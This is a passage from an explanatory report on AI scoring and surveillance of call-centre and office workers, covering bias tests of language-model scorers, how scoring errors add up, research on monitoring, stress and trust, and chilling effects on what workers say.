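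The researchers then made copies of each transcript with one detail changed. Some copies gave the worker a different name or pronouns. Some also added wording associated with an ethnic group or religion, such as "Inshallah", or a remark that the worker's screen reader was catching up. In others, the worker was more polite, formal, direct or sympathetic. Others left the conversation unchanged but added a header with the worker's past scores, the worker's job title, facts about the customer or notes from earlier coaching. A language model and human checkers screened the rewritten conversations to make sure they meant the same thing as the originals.

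The main measure is the counterfactual flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the answer changed. If a model gives "Michael" and "Priya" different answers in 7 of 100 pairs of calls that are identical except for the name, its flip rate is 7 percent. The researchers also measured how much the models' scores for confidence and coaching changed on a scale of 0 to 100. To see how much of the change was random, they had the models mark unchanged transcripts more than once.

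| What changed | Answers that flipped, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Worker's gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Worker's past scores | 9.0% |
| Facts about the customer | 9.6% |
| Name and wording suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

On a 50-item scorecard, a flip rate of 9.7 percent would change about five marks, compared with about two from random variation. The coaching notes had the largest effect and also moved the models' scores for "areas for improvement" by an average of 26 points. If a system wrongly criticises a worker's empathy once and the note goes into her file, a model given that note may be more likely to find fault with her empathy again.

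The average flip rate for a model ranged from 5.4 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. Neither accuracy nor consistency reliably predicted a model's flip rate. GPT-5 mini was right about 81 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini about 79 percent, but their flip rates were 6.3 and 10.9 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave the same answer when it marked the same transcript again, yet its flip rate was 10.6 percent, so an employer that tested it only by running each call twice would have missed the problem.

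The flip rate counts changes that help the worker the same as changes that hurt the worker. Some of these changes may cancel out, and the rate doesn't show how many, so a rate of 9.7 percent doesn't mean that workers from one ethnic group lose 9.7 percent of their marks.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight of the models to be fair. The flip rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points for seven and rose by 0.3 points for the eighth. An employer can reduce some of these effects more by withholding the worker's name, past scores and coaching notes from the model. But it can't remove the worker's way of speaking without changing the conversation it wants to assess.

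Newer models have replaced several of those in the study, and they may be fairer, because the larger models tested generally were. Employers would need to repeat the test on the model they use, and again whenever the vendor replaces it.

### From wrong marks to wrong scores

Small error rates add up on a long scorecard. If each call is scored on 50 items with 98 percent accuracy per item, as assumed earlier for Co-op Legal Services, and the mistakes are independent, about 64 percent of calls get at least one wrong mark (1 − 0.98^50).

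In Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' test, accuracy ranged from 66 to 94 percent. Two-thirds of the questions were subjective, and the researchers balanced the "yes" and "no" answers, so a scorecard of simple checks may be easier to mark. But even at 94 percent accuracy, a 50-item scorecard would have three wrong marks on average, and only about 5 percent of such scorecards would be entirely correct.

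Mistakes aren't independent, because one bad transcript can cause errors on many items. If the 98 percent model's mistakes always came in groups of five on the same call, it would still average one mistake per call, but 80 percent of the scorecards would be correct and 20 percent would have five wrong marks. A manager who looked at a few scorecards might see no problem.

The effect of scoring errors also depends on how well the worker did. Wrong marks are as likely to raise as to lower the score of someone who met half the criteria, but they can only lower the score of someone who met them all. If 50 criteria are weighted equally, one wrong mark lowers a perfect score of 100 by 2 points. But if five of the criteria are critical and failing any of them reduces the score to zero, software that is 98 percent accurate on each would give a zero to almost 10 percent of perfect calls.

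### Whether scoring every call is fairer

Employers and vendors often argue that scoring every call is fairer than judging a worker on a handful. *Summarizing Behaviour* (Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, 2016), a study of human scorers, reports that supervisors traditionally check only 2 to 10 calls per worker per month. With so few, the calls checked can easily be worse than the worker's usual ones.

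Scoring every call, rather than a small sample, removes most of the chance error in a worker's average score. Suppose the scores for a worker's calls have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of the checked calls and the worker's true average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of calls checked, which is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, for five calls and 10/√400, or 0.5 points, for 400 calls.

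Averaging scores over many calls doesn't remove a bias that affects every call. If the software takes an average of 3 points off the scores of workers with a certain accent, their average over 400 calls is still 3 points too low. Suppose Northgate pays a monthly bonus for an average of at least 80, and a worker's calls deserve an average of 82. If the averages follow a normal distribution, her chance of missing the bonus in a given month is as follows:

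| Calls scored | No accent bias | Accent costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 400 | Almost 0% | 98% |

Without the bias, full coverage is clearly fairer to her, because with a sample of five calls she would miss a bonus she had earned about four times a year. With the bias, she gets the bonus in about five months out of twelve under sampling, but almost never under full coverage. Her average under full coverage is still usually closer to the one she deserves than it would be under sampling, but it is wrong in the same direction every month.

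Monitoring every call also finds rare problems. If a worker gives dangerous advice on 1 percent of her calls, a sample of five has only a 5 percent chance of including one. A month of 400 calls would include about four. This benefits customers, provided the software recognises the advice as dangerous.

Full coverage therefore reduces the effect of luck on a worker's score, but it does not remove bias. The flips in the fairness study mostly average out over 400 calls if they help and hurt her equally often, but they stay in her score if they usually go in one direction.

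More data can help an employer find a bias, but only if the employer has another set of scores to compare with the software's. A lower average for one group doesn't prove bias, since that group may get harder calls. Northgate could have several supervisors score a few hundred calls by workers with different accents and compare their scores with the software's. If the software's scores are lower than the supervisors' only for some accents, the software is probably biased against those accents. The comparison could miss a bias that the supervisors share.

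### How consistent human scorers are

The software's mistakes are a reason to prefer human scorers only if people do better, and people disagree a great deal on many scorecard items. Danieli and colleagues had eight quality supervisors from one of Europe's largest call-centre companies mark recorded calls. Three marked the same set of calls to the Paris public transport authority, and the other five marked the same set of calls to an Italian computer help desk.

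The study measured agreement between supervisors with a version of kappa for more than two people, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the French calls, the supervisors agreed perfectly on whether the worker followed the opening procedure. Kappa was 0.08 for whether she listened actively and asked relevant questions. It was −0.13 for whether she used positive words, which means they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everyone passes, as on the listening question, but many workers failed the question about positive words.

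In a separate test, two of the annotators re-marked some of the calls weeks later and mostly gave the same answers as before. Different supervisors may therefore apply different standards, each fairly consistently, so Priya's score could depend on who marks her calls.

People who rate calls don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier marks. In *Development and testing of the KERNset* (Smits, Keizer and colleagues, 2017), trained raters used a five-point scale to mark 114 calls in which Dutch nurses assessed patients by phone. Two raters from outside the nurse's organisation gave the same mark 45 percent of the time. When a rater marked the same call again about four weeks later, the two marks matched 55 percent of the time. Most of the marks that didn't match differed by only one point.

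A language model may judge conversations about as well as people do. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) compared human experts with a model on conversations that tested conflict resolution and project management. The experts' agreement with each other (kappa) was 0.45 to 0.64, and the model agreed with them about as well. These weren't customer service calls, so employers would have to check whether the result holds for their own scorecards.

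Human disagreement also affects how to interpret software's accuracy figures. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues compared each model's answer with the majority vote of three people. If two annotators said "yes" and one said "no", a model that answered "no" counted as wrong, though its answer may have been reasonable. When supervisors can't agree on what counts as positive words, more accurate software can't resolve their disagreement. Danieli and colleagues suggest splitting questions that cover several things, so that listening and asking relevant questions would become separate items.

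Human and machine errors also spread differently. If several supervisors mark a worker's calls, the errors of strict and lenient supervisors partly cancel out. If one strict supervisor marks them all, that strictness stays in the worker's score, like the accent bias in the software, but it affects only that supervisor's team. A vendor's model that is too strict about something can affect every worker at every firm that uses the model in the same way.

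### Who pays for each mistake

Some mistakes take up workers' time during the call. At the Chinese power company where Qin and colleagues interviewed staff, the AI assistant often failed to transcribe customers who had strong accents or spoke Cantonese. It split phone numbers into pieces, and its transcript of a 30-minute call could stop after 10 or 15 minutes. One worker said its alerts about customers' tone, which were based on volume, often flagged a normal voice as a bad attitude.

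These were mistakes about the customers' speech, but the workers had to deal with them. They typed in the missing digits and corrected forms that the assistant had filled in. One said she might have finished sooner by writing a summary herself than by trimming the draft. Some corrections also mattered to the customer. The system used the address to select the power supply unit responsible for a job, so an uncorrected error in the address could send the job to the wrong unit.

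The workers also found the assistant useful, particularly for remembering addresses and following customers who talked fast. When one man's headset broke and he couldn't hear the caller, he continued the call by reading the live transcript. Qin and colleagues studied a single call centre and didn't measure whether the assistant saved time overall.

The table shows who usually pays for the main kinds of mistake.

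| Mistake | Who pays first | Who may pay later |
|---|---|---|
| False alert on a message | The reviewer, in time | The worker, if the reviewer wrongly escalates it |
| Missed violation | The client or customer it harms | The firm, in fines or compensation |
| Scorecard item wrongly failed | The worker | The supervisor who handles her complaint |
| Scorecard item wrongly passed | The customer, for example if nobody checked who was calling | The firm, if the customer complains |
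| Error in a live transcript or form | The worker who corrects it | The customer, if she misses it |
| False alert about a customer's tone | The worker, in attention | The customer, if she becomes defensive |
| Bias against an accent | Workers with that accent | The firm, if they leave or sue |

The firm pays for its reviewers' time, so it has a strong reason to reduce false alerts, which it can do by flagging only the most suspicious messages. Suppose the bank in the first example does this and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of innocent messages instead of 2 percent, but catches only 70 percent of violations instead of 95 percent. Its reviewers get about 207 alerts a day instead of 2,009, and their daily work falls from 100 hours to about 10. Missed violations rise from one every two days to three a day. The bank saves money immediately, while the clients harmed by those violations may not find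 out for years, if ever.

Wrong marks on a scorecard cost the firm less than false alerts, because nobody at the firm has to review them. A worker who wants to find them has to check the scorecards herself. With 400 calls a month and a wrong mark on 64 percent of them, Priya would have about 255 faulty scorecards. At five minutes each, comparing all 400 scorecards with their transcripts would take her 33 hours, or most of a working week. She would probably check only her lowest scores, and only if Northgate gave her access to the transcripts and time away from the phones.

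## Effects on performance, stress and trust

An employer might reasonably accept some wrong scores if monitoring improved the service enough. Suppose a new worker at Northgate Energy misunderstands the rule on cancellation fees. A supervisor who checks five of her calls a month may not notice for weeks, by which time dozens of customers could have paid a fee they didn't owe. Software that scores every call could catch the mistake on her first day, and her supervisor could explain the rule before her next shift. Fewer customers would be overcharged, and she would get help early instead of a bad review at the end of the month.

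Using the same software for every call also gives Northgate a single standard, in place of the judgments of supervisors who often disagree. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a report on a survey of employers, lists more consistent and objective decisions among the potential benefits of software that does managers' work.

Help for new staff could save a lot of money. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work*, cite industry estimates that about 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year and that each departure costs US firms $10,000 to $20,000. At those rates, turnover costs a centre with 100 agents $600,000 to $1.2 million a year. Supervisors also spend much of their time coaching the replacements.

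Some kinds of study can show better than others whether monitoring affects performance, stress or trust. If researchers randomly choose which workers get a tool, the groups differ at first only by chance, so a clear difference later is probably an effect of the tool. If researchers follow the same workers over time without random assignment, they can rule out fixed differences between people, but not other changes at the same time, such as a new manager. A one-off survey can show that monitored workers report more stress, but the reason might be that employers monitor stressful jobs more closely.

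### AI suggestions for new staff

The best evidence for the employer's case concerns help for new staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a US software company. Of these, 1,636 got the AI assistant described earlier, which suggested replies during chats. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training. As a result, agents in the same team got access in different months.

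Because the assistant was introduced gradually, the economists could compare the change in each agent's output after getting access with the change over the same months among agents without access. After adjusting for how long each agent had been in the job, they found that the assistant raised output by 0.30 chats an hour, or 15 percent. Simply comparing agents who had the assistant with those who never got it would overstate the effect. The first group resolved 2.5 chats an hour with the assistant and the second resolved 1.7, but the first group had already resolved 2.0 an hour before getting it.

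Output rose most among less skilled and less experienced agents, by about 30 percent. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled and experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers became more polite, and fewer new agents left.

Agents seem to have learned from the suggestions. During software outages, when no suggestions appeared, those who had used the assistant still did better than they had before getting it. The improvement was largest among those who had followed its advice most closely.

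The managers chose who got access first, so this was not a random trial. However, the economists found similar effects on speed when they used only the date each agent's team, office or company first got the assistant. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents also gave similar results, although the economists had no data on its control group and had to compare the pilot agents with others. These checks make it likely that the assistant caused the gains at this company.

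*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, randomised trial that found smaller benefits. The e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 new chat agents for four weeks in early 2024. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a solution, which only the agent could see. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2 percent, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. Average customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The effects may have been small partly because agents used the drafts in only about a fifth of their chats.

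Agents' access to the assistant made no significant difference to how many customers came back with the same problem within three days (about 38 percent). Among the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, the assistant lowered ratings and led more customers to come back. Ni and colleagues suggest that it disrupted how these agents moved between several chats at once. The trial gives strong evidence of these effects, but weaker evidence for that explanation.

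### Why suggestions are not evidence for scoring

Both studies compared agents who had suggestions with agents who didn't, and the employers measured both groups' performance. At the software company, managers tracked handling times, resolution rates and customer satisfaction, and gave each agent feedback every week. The managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay. The 15 percent gain is therefore the effect of adding suggestions to a job the company already monitored closely. It doesn't show what happens when an employer starts to score what workers say.

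An employee can use a suggestion from the system straight away, or ignore it if it is wrong. A score may show only that she failed, without showing what to say next time, and it can cost her a bonus.

If an employer scored agents on how often they accept AI suggestions, the best agents might get worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed the suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Scoring them on it would give them another reason to do so.

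A standard that leaves out something important can also make service worse, even if the software applies it correctly to every worker. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth describes call-centre workers who ask confused callers unnecessary questions to satisfy an AI system.

### Monitoring, stress and performance

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, mostly in systems that did not use AI. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 63 studies covering 70 separate samples. It expressed the link between monitoring and each outcome as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no link.

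| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Monitoring's links with stress and satisfaction are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 percent of the monitored staff had above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of the others. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects could do serious harm, because people may work under monitoring for hours a day over many years. The result for performance weakens one of employers' main reasons for monitoring, which is to improve performance. The link with counterproductive behaviour may reflect a loss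 of trust, as workers who feel their employer distrusts them may put in less effort.

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between studies. For performance, Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.10 around the average of −0.01. If they are normally distributed, monitoring is associated with better performance in almost half of settings and worse performance in the rest. For stress, the standard deviation is 0.18, so on the same assumption monitoring would be associated with less stress in about a quarter of settings.

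It is also hard to tell whether monitoring causes the stress. The average correlation between the two was 0.00 in laboratory studies, nearly all of which were experiments, which can show causes. It was 0.16 in studies of real workplaces, but most of these compared people or workplaces that may have differed in other ways. But the experiments may have been too artificial to cause much stress. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, whereas in a real job a bad score can cost someone a bonus.

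Feedback from the monitoring system, which the argument about faster coaching depends on, was associated with worse results for workers. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it. For satisfaction, the correlation was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it. These figures come from only four samples for stress and two for satisfaction. All the samples without feedback came from laboratories, while most of those with feedback came from workplaces, so the setting may explain part of the difference.

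Other research is more favourable to employers. Carroll (2006) combined studies of monitoring used to give feedback and found that more monitoring went with better performance. One of the two field studies in *The Invisible Eye?* used data collected over time and found that call quality was better when employees' performance was assessed more often. This supports the argument that frequent checks help workers and customers, but a well-run team might both assess people more often and handle calls better. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers have more positive attitudes when employers monitor them more openly and less invasively.

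Very little of this evidence is about AI that analyses speech. Half the studies in the review by Siegel and colleagues date from 2009 or earlier, long before employers could give every transcript to a language model. Most took place in call centres or laboratories, and the review has no separate result for software that analyses words or voices. AI scoring could be more stressful than older monitoring because it covers every call, or less stressful if workers find it fairer, and the review's averages can't show which.

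### What recent surveys add

A large European survey found a small link between digital monitoring and poor health. Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026), in *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, analysed telephone interviews held in spring 2022 with 27,242 workers. Workers who said their employer used digital devices to monitor them had 11 percent higher odds of reporting work-related stress, depression or anxiety. About 28 percent of all participants reported such problems, and an 11 percent increase in the odds would raise that to about 30 percent.

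The survey covered many kinds of monitoring and many jobs, and it questioned each person only once. It may understate the harm, because the researchers adjusted for time pressure and lack of autonomy, which monitoring might worsen. It may also overstate the harm, if people who are already stressed are more likely to notice and report monitoring.

Some studies that questioned workers more than once found benefits. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points. Monitoring was associated with better performance, whether it was meant to develop staff or to prevent problems. Deng, Lu and colleagues, in *The power of precision*, found that algorithmic monitoring was associated with a stronger sense that the organisation was fair, which was associated with greater well-being. Some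 workers may well prefer a uniform rule to a supervisor with favourites. But even in repeated surveys, people who already like their employer may give more favourable answers about both monitoring and their own well-being.

In call centres, other uses of AI make the effects of monitoring harder to isolate. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), the call-centre researcher Sean O'Brady said that chatbots deal with simple requests and leave workers with more complicated calls from angrier customers. He also reported that more workers were taking stress leave. *S. Korea* (Jae Lee, 2026) reports that 63.1 percent of call-centre workers in a South Korean survey had dealt with customers' complaints about AI systems at their workplace. If an employer introduces a chatbot and AI scoring in the same year, a survey can't easily show which made the work more stressful.

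Dencik and colleagues interviewed call-centre workers in the UK and Greece who had concerns about new technology, but tended to blame the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers rather than the software. The interviews are good evidence of how workers explain their problems, but not of how common those problems are or what caused them.

There is also a little evidence on whether managers now spend more time coaching. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in a survey by Calabrio, which sells contact-centre software, 67 percent of agents had monthly check-ins with their managers, up from 49 percent a year earlier. This would fit the claim that software gives managers more time for their staff, but the survey doesn't show that software caused the increase, and Calabrio has an interest in a favourable result.

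### Monitoring by an algorithm or a person

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes four experiments comparing monitoring by AI with monitoring by people. This comparison may be relevant to Northgate if its supervisors already listen to calls. In two of the experiments, participants from a US university met on Zoom to think of themes for a theme park. The researchers told them that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring and evaluating their work in real time. After three minutes, the observer sent a message saying the group needed more ideas. Each participant then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had created.

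In the first of these experiments, with 157 students, 31 percent of those who thought an AI was monitoring them criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared with 7 percent of those with a human observer. The students in the AI group also came up with fewer ideas, 6.1 on average compared with 8.4. But the research assistant spoke to the students, while the AI's message came in writing, which might have affected the results.

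The second experiment, with 117 participants, removed this difference by having both observers stay in the meeting without video and send written messages. About 12 percent criticised the AI, and nobody criticised the human observer. Participants produced an average of 6.2 ideas with the AI and 7.7 with the human observer. They also felt less autonomy under the AI, averaging 3.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6 under the human observer.

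Because Schlund and Zitek assigned the observers at random, these experiments are good evidence that people react worse to an AI observer than to a human one in a short creative task. They don't show that AI monitoring reduces performance compared with no monitoring, because everyone had an observer. They also can't show whether call-centre workers would get used to the software after a few months. Loss of autonomy statistically explained the extra criticism but not the smaller number of ideas, so the reason for the lower output is unclear.

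In another of the experiments, 107 people recalled times when an AI had monitored them and times when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy and a stronger wish to resist when the monitor was an AI. These were real experiences, but people may have recalled very different situations for the two, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the AI caused the difference.

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking by humans, because they worried less about negative judgment. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two are compatible if people mainly dislike being judged. A private reminder to slow down involves no human judge, while software that sends a score to a manager adds an automatic judgment to the manager's own.

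### Coaching and evaluation

Employers can use the results of monitoring to help workers improve (coaching) or to judge their performance (evaluation), often for decisions about pay or discipline. Schlund and Zitek compared these uses in their fourth experiment by asking 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their completed calls. The researchers randomly varied whether an algorithm or a person analysed the calls, and whether the purpose was to evaluate workers or give them feedback for their development. The table shows the average answers, where higher numbers mean more autonomy or a stronger intention to quit.

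| Purpose | Who analysed the calls | Perceived autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation | Person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development | Algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development | Person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

When monitoring was used for evaluation, people monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomy than people monitored by a person, but their intention to quit did not differ significantly. When monitoring was used for development, neither autonomy nor intention to quit differed significantly. For people monitored by the algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to development raised autonomy by 0.69 points, about twice as much as replacing the algorithm with a person did when the purpose was evaluation.

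This is good evidence that the stated purpose of monitoring affects how people expect to feel. However, the participants only imagined the job, whereas real workers can see what their employer does with the results, such as whether a manager uses a coaching note against them.

Surveys of real call-centre workers are consistent with the experiment's results. In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) used survey data from 1,894 US workers, along with interviews and focus groups. They found less emotional exhaustion among workers whose monitoring was fair and helped them develop. In *Making call center jobs better*, a report for a US union, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) also found less stress where employers used monitoring to develop staff rather than discipline them. Neither survey can show that the purpose of monitoring caused the difference, because managers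 who use it for coaching may also be better in other ways.

Managers can use the same transcript to coach a worker or to justify dismissing her. O'Brady told Isaacs that managers who want to dismiss someone can now use AI transcripts to find every mistake that person has made. Even the best workers make mistakes, so a manager could build such a case against almost anyone. A worker who knows this has good reason to distrust a promise that the scores are only for coaching, and she may also become more careful about what she says.

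Trust also depends on whether workers think the system takes their circumstances into account. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) studied people who do paid tasks through online platforms. It argues that whether workers comply with monitoring or resist it depends partly on whether the monitoring takes their behaviour out of context. A call-centre worker may accept a low mark for a long silence if she can explain that the billing system had crashed and someone can then change the mark.

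*The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digital workplaces, concludes that monitoring can do less harm to workers' autonomy if employers present it as a way to help them improve and keep the feedback separate from automatic discipline. Northgate could do this by showing scores only to the worker for her first three months and keeping them out of her personnel file. To test whether scoring helps, it could also randomly assign some teams to private scores, some to scores that managers can see, and some to no AI scores. After six months it could compare the teams' stress, staff turnover and repeat calls from customers. It shouldn't judge success by the AI scores, because workers may have learned to say whatever raises them.

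## Chilling effects on what workers say

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear being watched or punished. Workers who learn which phrases raise their scores may also learn which subjects to avoid. This is harder to detect than a scoring error because there is no record of what workers chose not to say.

A worker's silence is a chilling effect of monitoring only if what she left unsaid was lawful, she would have said it without the monitoring, and she hasn't said it elsewhere. Other changes can look much the same from outside. Monitoring may deter real misconduct, which is often why an employer installs it. A worker may also stay quiet out of politeness, as she would if only the customer could hear her, or say the same thing through another channel, such as a phone call or a chat in the car park.

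### Four hard cases

Suppose Daniel, the trader from the earlier example, really has been hinting to clients about unpublished results, and stops when he learns that the bank screens his messages. The screening has deterred misconduct. But if he also stops warning clients that buying shares just before results is risky, because the software might mistake the warning for a tip, they lose lawful advice. The number of flagged messages would fall in either case, and also if he moved his hints to a private phone, like the off-channel messages that led to fines for banks.

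Priya used to tell Northgate's customers about its cheapest plan when they struggled to pay, but she stopped after the company began scoring calls partly on sales. Her silence is a chilling effect if nobody told her to stop and she only suspects that she will lose points when a customer switches to a cheaper plan. If her manager told her not to mention the plan, the problem is the instruction. A chilling effect like this is easy to miss because the call stays polite and the customer never learns what Priya left out.

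A nurse notices that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. She used to report such errors in the ward's chat, but the hospital now screens the chat, and she worries that managers will use the message against her or her colleague. If she phones the ward manager instead, the error is still reported, but the next shift can't look it up. If she tells nobody, the patient may come to harm. Her silence wouldn't count as deterrence of misconduct, because reporting the error breaks no rule, even if the dose did.

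Some colleagues stop comparing their pay in a team chat when their employer adds screening software. If they carry on over lunch, the discussion has moved rather than stopped, but a colleague who works from home can no longer take part. Such talk is often lawful, and a later section covers the laws that protect it.

### From monitoring to silence

The claim that monitoring silences workers who discuss pay needs separate evidence for each step: that they know or suspect software analyses their chat, that they expect a flagged message could harm them, and that this stops them from talking. Workers are usually also unsure which messages the software flags.

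| Link | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Awareness of monitoring | Talk about pay falls when the employer announces the software, but not when it starts using the software secretly |
| Uncertainty about the criteria | Staff who can read the criteria avoid fewer harmless subjects than staff who can't |
| Expected penalty | Staff with a credible promise that flags won't lead to discipline talk more freely under the same software |
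| Silence | Talk about pay falls across all channels, while staff still have the same reasons to discuss it |

Uncertainty about what the software looks for can make a small risk seem large to a worker. Suppose sending a message to compare pay is worth £20 to her, because it might help her ask for a raise, and losing her job would cost her £10,000. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the message will get her dismissed, the expected loss is £10, so she sends it. If she has no idea what the software looks for and puts the chance at 1 in 200, the expected loss is £50, so she keeps quiet, even though the true chance could be the same in both cases.

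Monitoring can chill speech even when workers know exactly what is prohibited. If an employer announces that it will discipline anyone who mentions pay, staff know to avoid that subject. Vague criteria lead them to avoid related subjects too, such as overtime or the cost of living.

Some employers don't tell workers everything their monitoring systems look for. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) quotes a worker whose employer used AI to look for violations on a webcam feed. The worker knew that some actions, such as pointing a phone at the screen, counted as violations, but nobody had explained what the others were. That system monitored video, but a worker whose employer screens chat with a hidden word list is in much the same position.

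### Studies of workers

There is little direct evidence about workers, and most of it doesn't concern AI that analyses speech. In one of the more relevant experiments, *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed a large group of full-time US workers online. Some learned that workplace surveillance produces data that can train AI to replicate their expertise. Workers who were aware of this withheld some of what they knew.

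This is good evidence for the awareness link because it comes from an experiment rather than a comparison of different workplaces. But the motive differs from the one in the definition. These workers were protecting their careers from AI that could do their jobs, whereas the nurse fears what a manager will do with her message. In the economists' model, workers would stop withholding knowledge if they owned their data, which suggests the problem is what the employer can do with the words more than the recording itself.

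Management researchers call speaking up about ideas and problems at work "voice". Kensbock and Stöckmann (2021), in *Big brother is watching you*, conclude that surveillance through technology undermines both voice and learning during digital transformation, when a company moves more of its work onto digital systems. This fits the case of the nurse. But companies often change jobs and teams during that period too, which could make people quieter even without monitoring.

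Some workers describe holding back, such as a teacher who hid her disagreement with a lesson plan from emotion-inference software. She described knowing she was monitored, fearing a consequence and keeping a lawful opinion to herself. This is one person's account, and she was hiding signs of disagreement rather than deleting a message.

In the Zoom experiments described in the last section, however, students were more likely to criticise the monitoring when they thought the observer was an AI. Monitoring can therefore provoke speech as well as suppress it. But the students were complaining to researchers who couldn't fire them, and a worker may make the same complaints to an interviewer but not to her boss.

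Workers also take complaints outside company channels. *It's Always a Losing Game* documents many on Reddit, and alters the wording of the posts it quotes to keep the workers anonymous. An employer that looked only at its own chat could wrongly conclude that these workers were keeping quiet or were content.

The direct evidence on union talk is weaker still. Tung and colleagues, who work for the National Employment Law Project, a US group that campaigns for workers' rights, list the suppression of collective action among the harms of workplace surveillance. The claim is plausible, since organising requires people to talk before they have any protection in numbers. To test it, researchers would have to compare union talk among similar workers with and without monitoring, in every channel they use, which is hard because those workers have good reason not to tell a stranger about it.

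### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden leaks

Researchers have better measurements of how people behave online when they learn of government surveillance. In June 2013, news organisations began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the agency's internet surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then read less about subjects that might look suspicious.

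Penney took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb". The articles had over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney then used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of something before and after an event. In simplified form, the equation is:

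Y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D + b₃s

Y is the number of views in a month, and t is the number of months since the study began. D is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and s is the number of months since the leaks. b₂ measures the sudden drop, and b₃ the change in the monthly trend.

Across all 48 articles, views fell at once by about 995,000 a month, over 30 percent of the May 2013 total. The article on Hamas distorted the results because its traffic soared during two wars in Gaza. Without it, the immediate drop was about 694,000 views, or 24 percent. The trend also reversed, from growth of about 41,400 views a month to a decline of about 26,100 a month (a change, b₃, of about −67,500).

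Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by about 15 percent at the same time, which explains all but roughly 9 percentage points of the drop in views of terrorism-related articles. Penney checked 34 articles on infrastructure security and found no significant drop. This makes a chilling effect more likely. So does the timing, because the NSA's surveillance had begun years before and only public awareness of it changed in June 2013.

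The lasting effect is less certain than the sudden one. When Penney kept the Hamas article in the data, the change in trend was no longer statistically significant. The study had no true control group, since the surveillance may have affected everyone, and its data stop after 14 months. Penney also couldn't tell whether people read about the same subjects on another site, so some of the missing views may have moved elsewhere.

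Penney also asked 415 people to rate the subjects on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average rating was 1.95 for the chance that reading about them would lead to trouble with the government, and 2.62 for the chance that respondents would avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Both averages are below the midpoint, but people thought they were more likely to avoid a subject than to get into trouble for reading about it. Even a weak fear of punishment may therefore be enough to make people avoid a subject when they lose little by avoiding it.

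### Reminding people of surveillance

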